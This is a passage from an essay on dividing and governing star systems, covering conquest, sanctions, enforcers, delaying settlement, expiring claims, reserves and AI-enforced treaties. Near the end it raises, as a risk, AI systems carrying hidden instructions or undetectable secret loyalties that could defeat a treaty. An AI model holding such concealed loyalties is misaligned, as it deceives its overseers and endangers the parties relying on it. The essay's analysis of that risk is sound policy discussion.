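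But conquest has also spread atrocities. Only about 165,000 of the six million Jews murdered in the Holocaust were German. Most of the others lived in countries that Germany had invaded or allied with. If German armies had been unable to cross borders, most of the victims would have been out of reach. This evidence makes it doubtful that a ban on conquest would have made the twentieth century worse.

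The comparison changes once people can create minds. A cruel ruler who can make digital beings does not need to invade anyone to find more victims, so secure borders would do less to limit the number of victims while still preventing their rescue. This seems to be the strongest argument against permanent defence-dominance, and it holds even if such rulers are rare, because one star could power an enormous number of minds.

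Threats from abroad can also force governments to reform. Russia's defeat in the Crimean War in 1856 convinced Alexander II that his country was falling behind, and in 1861 he freed more than twenty million serfs. But military competition favours whatever wins wars, including coercion. A century and a half earlier, Peter the Great had tightened serfdom to raise soldiers and taxes for his long war against Sweden. A world without conquest would remove this pressure both to free people and to coerce them. Its governments could be gentler than any that must fight to survive, or they could remain stupid and cruel for a very long time because no foreign threat would force them to change.

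### Dealing with an abusive holder

A holder with its own star needs little from anyone else, so excluding it from trade is a weak remedy. Even on Earth, where countries depend on one another for fuel and machinery, economic sanctions have a poor record. Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and Kimberly Elliott counted 40 successes in 115 cases in 1990. Robert Pape re-examined those 40 in 1997 and accepted only five. The neighbours of a star system could withhold news, art and rare materials, but a technologically mature holder would already have any useful invention they might try to withhold. A single neighbour that kept sending information would also defeat everyone else's ban.

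Payment might work better. Wiblin suggests that a civilisation that objects to another's conduct could probably end it with fewer resources through negotiation or trade than through war. When Britain abolished slavery in most of its empire in 1833, Parliament set aside £20 million, about 40 per cent of a year's government spending, to compensate the owners, while the people they had enslaved received nothing. Suppose the late group in the opening example uses ten of its 1,000 systems for something its neighbours abhor. If it would rather have twenty extra systems than continue, and its neighbours would rather lose twenty than let it continue, both sides gain from a deal. The danger is extortion, because a group that others will pay to stop has a reason to start something worse. Those paying would also need inspectors to check that the practice had ended.

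Persuasion takes few resources, since radio signals can cross any border, but governments can block them. North Korea fixes its citizens' radios to state stations and jams foreign broadcasts. Rulers who had designed their subjects to approve of them would have even less to fear from such broadcasts. Persuasion eventually becomes impossible between distant galaxies. A commenter on Jordan Stone's 2025 post writes that the expansion of the universe will cut off our group of galaxies from the rest in 100 to 150 billion years.

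Agreements made before settlers separate are more promising, because the settlers still depend on one another then. In *Introduction to the Vulnerable Universe Hypothesis*, Stone suggests a central enforcer for his cap on each holder's resources. The enforcer would keep enough resources to overpower any holder that broke the rules, and it could act against both torture and disasters that threaten a whole galaxy.

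The simple model of conquest shows a problem with this. Suppose there are 100 holders with one unit of resources each. If k is 9, an enforcer needs slightly more than 9 units, or about 8 per cent of everything, to defeat any one of them. If it becomes a tyrant, the others can still combine to remove it, which takes a little over 81 units. If k is 1,000, the enforcer needs more than 1,000 units, or about 91 per cent of everything, and the others could never remove it. When defence is that strong, a police force able to enforce the rules is already a hegemon. Stone also worries that the enforcer could become corrupt or change its values, and that its power to watch communications and draw borders would conflict with free will.

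Stone also considers relying on holders to act together against anyone who breaks the rules, with no central enforcer. But in the same model, 99 holders can't defeat the hundredth once k reaches 99. He expects that, among billions of civilisations, some would eventually ignore the rules anyway. He quotes a gentler idea from Jacob Watts, which is to build monitors into every civilisation's infrastructure. They would raise an alarm about dangerous projects and delete everything else they saw. But an alarm is useful only if somebody can respond, so the monitors would need some power to shut down the machines involved. They would also have to outlast the people who installed them. *Constraints on Interstellar Sovereignty* (2023) makes a similar point about interstellar missions, which would need effective management across generations just to reach their goals.

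If all these methods fail, neighbours can still contain an abuser by refusing to sell it stars, and a high k stops it from taking theirs. The abuser would then have only its original share to misuse, which is a good reason to keep original shares small.

### Delay

Outsiders have far more influence over settlers who don't yet have a star of their own, so MacAskill wants to delay widespread settlement. Governments could ban certain uses of space resources, or require many countries to approve them. These limits might take effect only after a trigger, such as the start of an intelligence explosion or the space economy reaching 1 per cent the size of Earth's. New laws and treaties could also make travel beyond the solar system conditional on international agreement, or allow it only for science. MacAskill thinks such a clause might meet little resistance today, when few governments take rapid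 expansion into space seriously.

That may not last. In February 2026 SpaceX made a city on the Moon its priority, with an uncrewed landing as early as 2027, according to the Space Settlement Institute's *Who Legally Owns the Land When SpaceX Builds a City* (2026). A company with buildings on the Moon will want to know who owns the land under them.

*Thomas Hobbes in Space* (2018) summarises one objection to delay, Nick Bostrom's argument that every second of it is an astronomical loss because the unused stars could have supported vast numbers of worthwhile lives. The loss is large in absolute terms but a tiny fraction of what the stars could support in total. A century is one ten-millionth of a billion years, and Toby Ord estimates that the expansion of the universe puts only about one part in five billion of the reachable galaxies out of range each year. On those figures, a century's delay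 would be worthwhile if it improved the eventual use of the stars by about a hundred-thousandth of one per cent. Bostrom himself concluded that reducing the risk of extinction matters much more than speed.

The more serious objection is that delay rewards whoever breaks the agreement. MacAskill discusses this as a prisoner's dilemma, using the example of the United States and China agreeing to slow AI development. Each side does better by racing whatever the other does, though both would prefer that neither raced. He hopes that spying would quickly expose a cheat, so that they would face the same choice repeatedly and could learn to cooperate.

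Launching ships to the stars is different, because the final move can't be repeated. Suppose two powers agree to wait, but one secretly sends ships to every star a year before the other. If their ships are equally fast, the cheat arrives first everywhere, and its machines have a year to multiply before the honest party's ships arrive. Strong defences then make the theft permanent, so nobody can punish it in a later round.

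A workable pact would therefore have to limit the industry needed for a mass launch as well as the launch itself. That industry takes years to build and is hard to hide. In the earlier example of collectors around the Sun, a one-month lead was worth little. Inspectors who found a breach within a month could thus keep the reward for cheating small, provided the honest party was ready to start building at once. With much faster machines, finding the breach within a month would be too slow.

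MacAskill thinks the world will probably not choose to delay settlement. He expects only a short period, perhaps a few years, between decision-makers realising that settlement is coming and it happening. He thinks that without new rules the likely result is "seizers keepers", which he considers very unlikely to be the best way to divide the stars.

A moratorium also needs rules for claims that people make while it lasts. *Frontier Justice*, an article on space law, describes Shelby County in Texas, where uncertain land titles and weak government led to feuds. In January 1842 a local newspaper reported that land there was worth ten cents an acre, down from more than twenty times as much. Armed men settled the disputes themselves, so the uncertainty did not keep people's options open.

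### Claims that expire and shares held back

MacAskill also proposes that major new laws and institutions should lapse unless people renew them. He cites Thomas Jefferson, who told James Madison that every constitution and law naturally expires after 19 years. A more recent precedent is Intelsat, the international project that built the first global network of communications satellites. Its members began with an interim agreement and started negotiating a permanent one after five years, which came into force four years later. Starting with a temporary agreement helped persuade countries other than the United States to join.

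The same idea could apply to claims in space, but somebody has to be able to enforce the expiry date. In 1898 Britain leased most of Hong Kong's territory from China for 99 years, and it handed back the whole colony in 1997, when China could easily have taken it. Cuba's government has wanted Guantánamo Bay back since the revolution of 1959, but it can't evict the United States, whose lease has no fixed end. In a defence-dominant world, every tenant would be that hard to evict, even after its lease expired.

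Distance makes this worse, because a ship travelling at half the speed of light would not reach a star more than 9.5 light-years away before a 19-year claim ran out. Temporary claims therefore make more sense inside the solar system, where owners still depend on others for sales, launch sites and spare parts. But a temporary claim also gives its holder a reason to strip an asteroid bare before the claim ends, so the terms would have to limit how much the holder could remove.

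MacAskill asks whether future generations and digital people, who can't yet speak for themselves, should receive part of space, and how many star systems should remain nature reserves, but says he has no good answers. Seabed law offers a possible way to reserve such shares. A company that wants to mine the deep ocean under the Law of the Sea convention can submit an area big enough for two mines of equal value. The International Seabed Authority then sets one half aside for itself or for developing countries. Because the company doesn't know which half it will keep, it has no reason to make one half worthless. Settlers could likewise divide a region into two equal parts and let a trustee choose one.

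Several organisations have smaller versions of this idea for places closer to Earth. Open Lunar, a space policy group, is developing Designated Lunar Areas to protect sites of scientific, cultural or environmental importance on the Moon. Its *June Updates* (2026) report that the work entered its concept phase this year. Common Wealth's *Star Wars* goes further and calls for all of space to remain a commons, like the deep sea and Antarctica. Plans for new territory can change, as Stone notes they did when governments that had expected to mine and fight over Antarctica later chose to keep it for science and wildlife.

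Nobody would have lived in a reserved star system long enough to build strong defences, so the trustee would have to guard it. If a trustee held 5,000 of the 10,000 systems in the opening example, it would be the largest holder, and nobody could force it to hand over the systems when the intended owners arrived. Dividing the reserve among many trustees would reduce that danger. They could also release shares gradually, which would stop anyone from claiming the whole reserve by making a billion copies of one digital person.

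### Treaties that enforce themselves

One of MacAskill's AI-enforced treaties, built into forces that both sides had inspected, could forbid early launches, require owners to give up expired claims, or protect a reserve. It would have to take effect before settlers left and be built into the machines they took with them.

Each country would need to understand the other's AI systems well enough to rule out hidden instructions. MacAskill relies on future progress in examining an AI system's internal workings to find out what it has learned. He also warns that AI systems could have secret loyalties that nobody can detect. In that case, a single hidden exception in one country's systems would leave the other country vulnerable if it obeyed the treaty. He notes that such treaties could be temporary, which would limit the damage from drafting errors.

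The strongest power would have to agree to all this while it could still hope to win everything. MacAskill argues that it should, because a guaranteed 80 per cent of a very large total is much better than an 80 per cent chance of all of it and a 20 per cent chance of nothing. This argument is persuasive for leaders who want comfort and security, since almost any share of the stars would provide both. Leaders who want as many stars as possible for a cause would value the two options equally, and would prefer to gamble if they thought their chance of winning was above 80 per cent.
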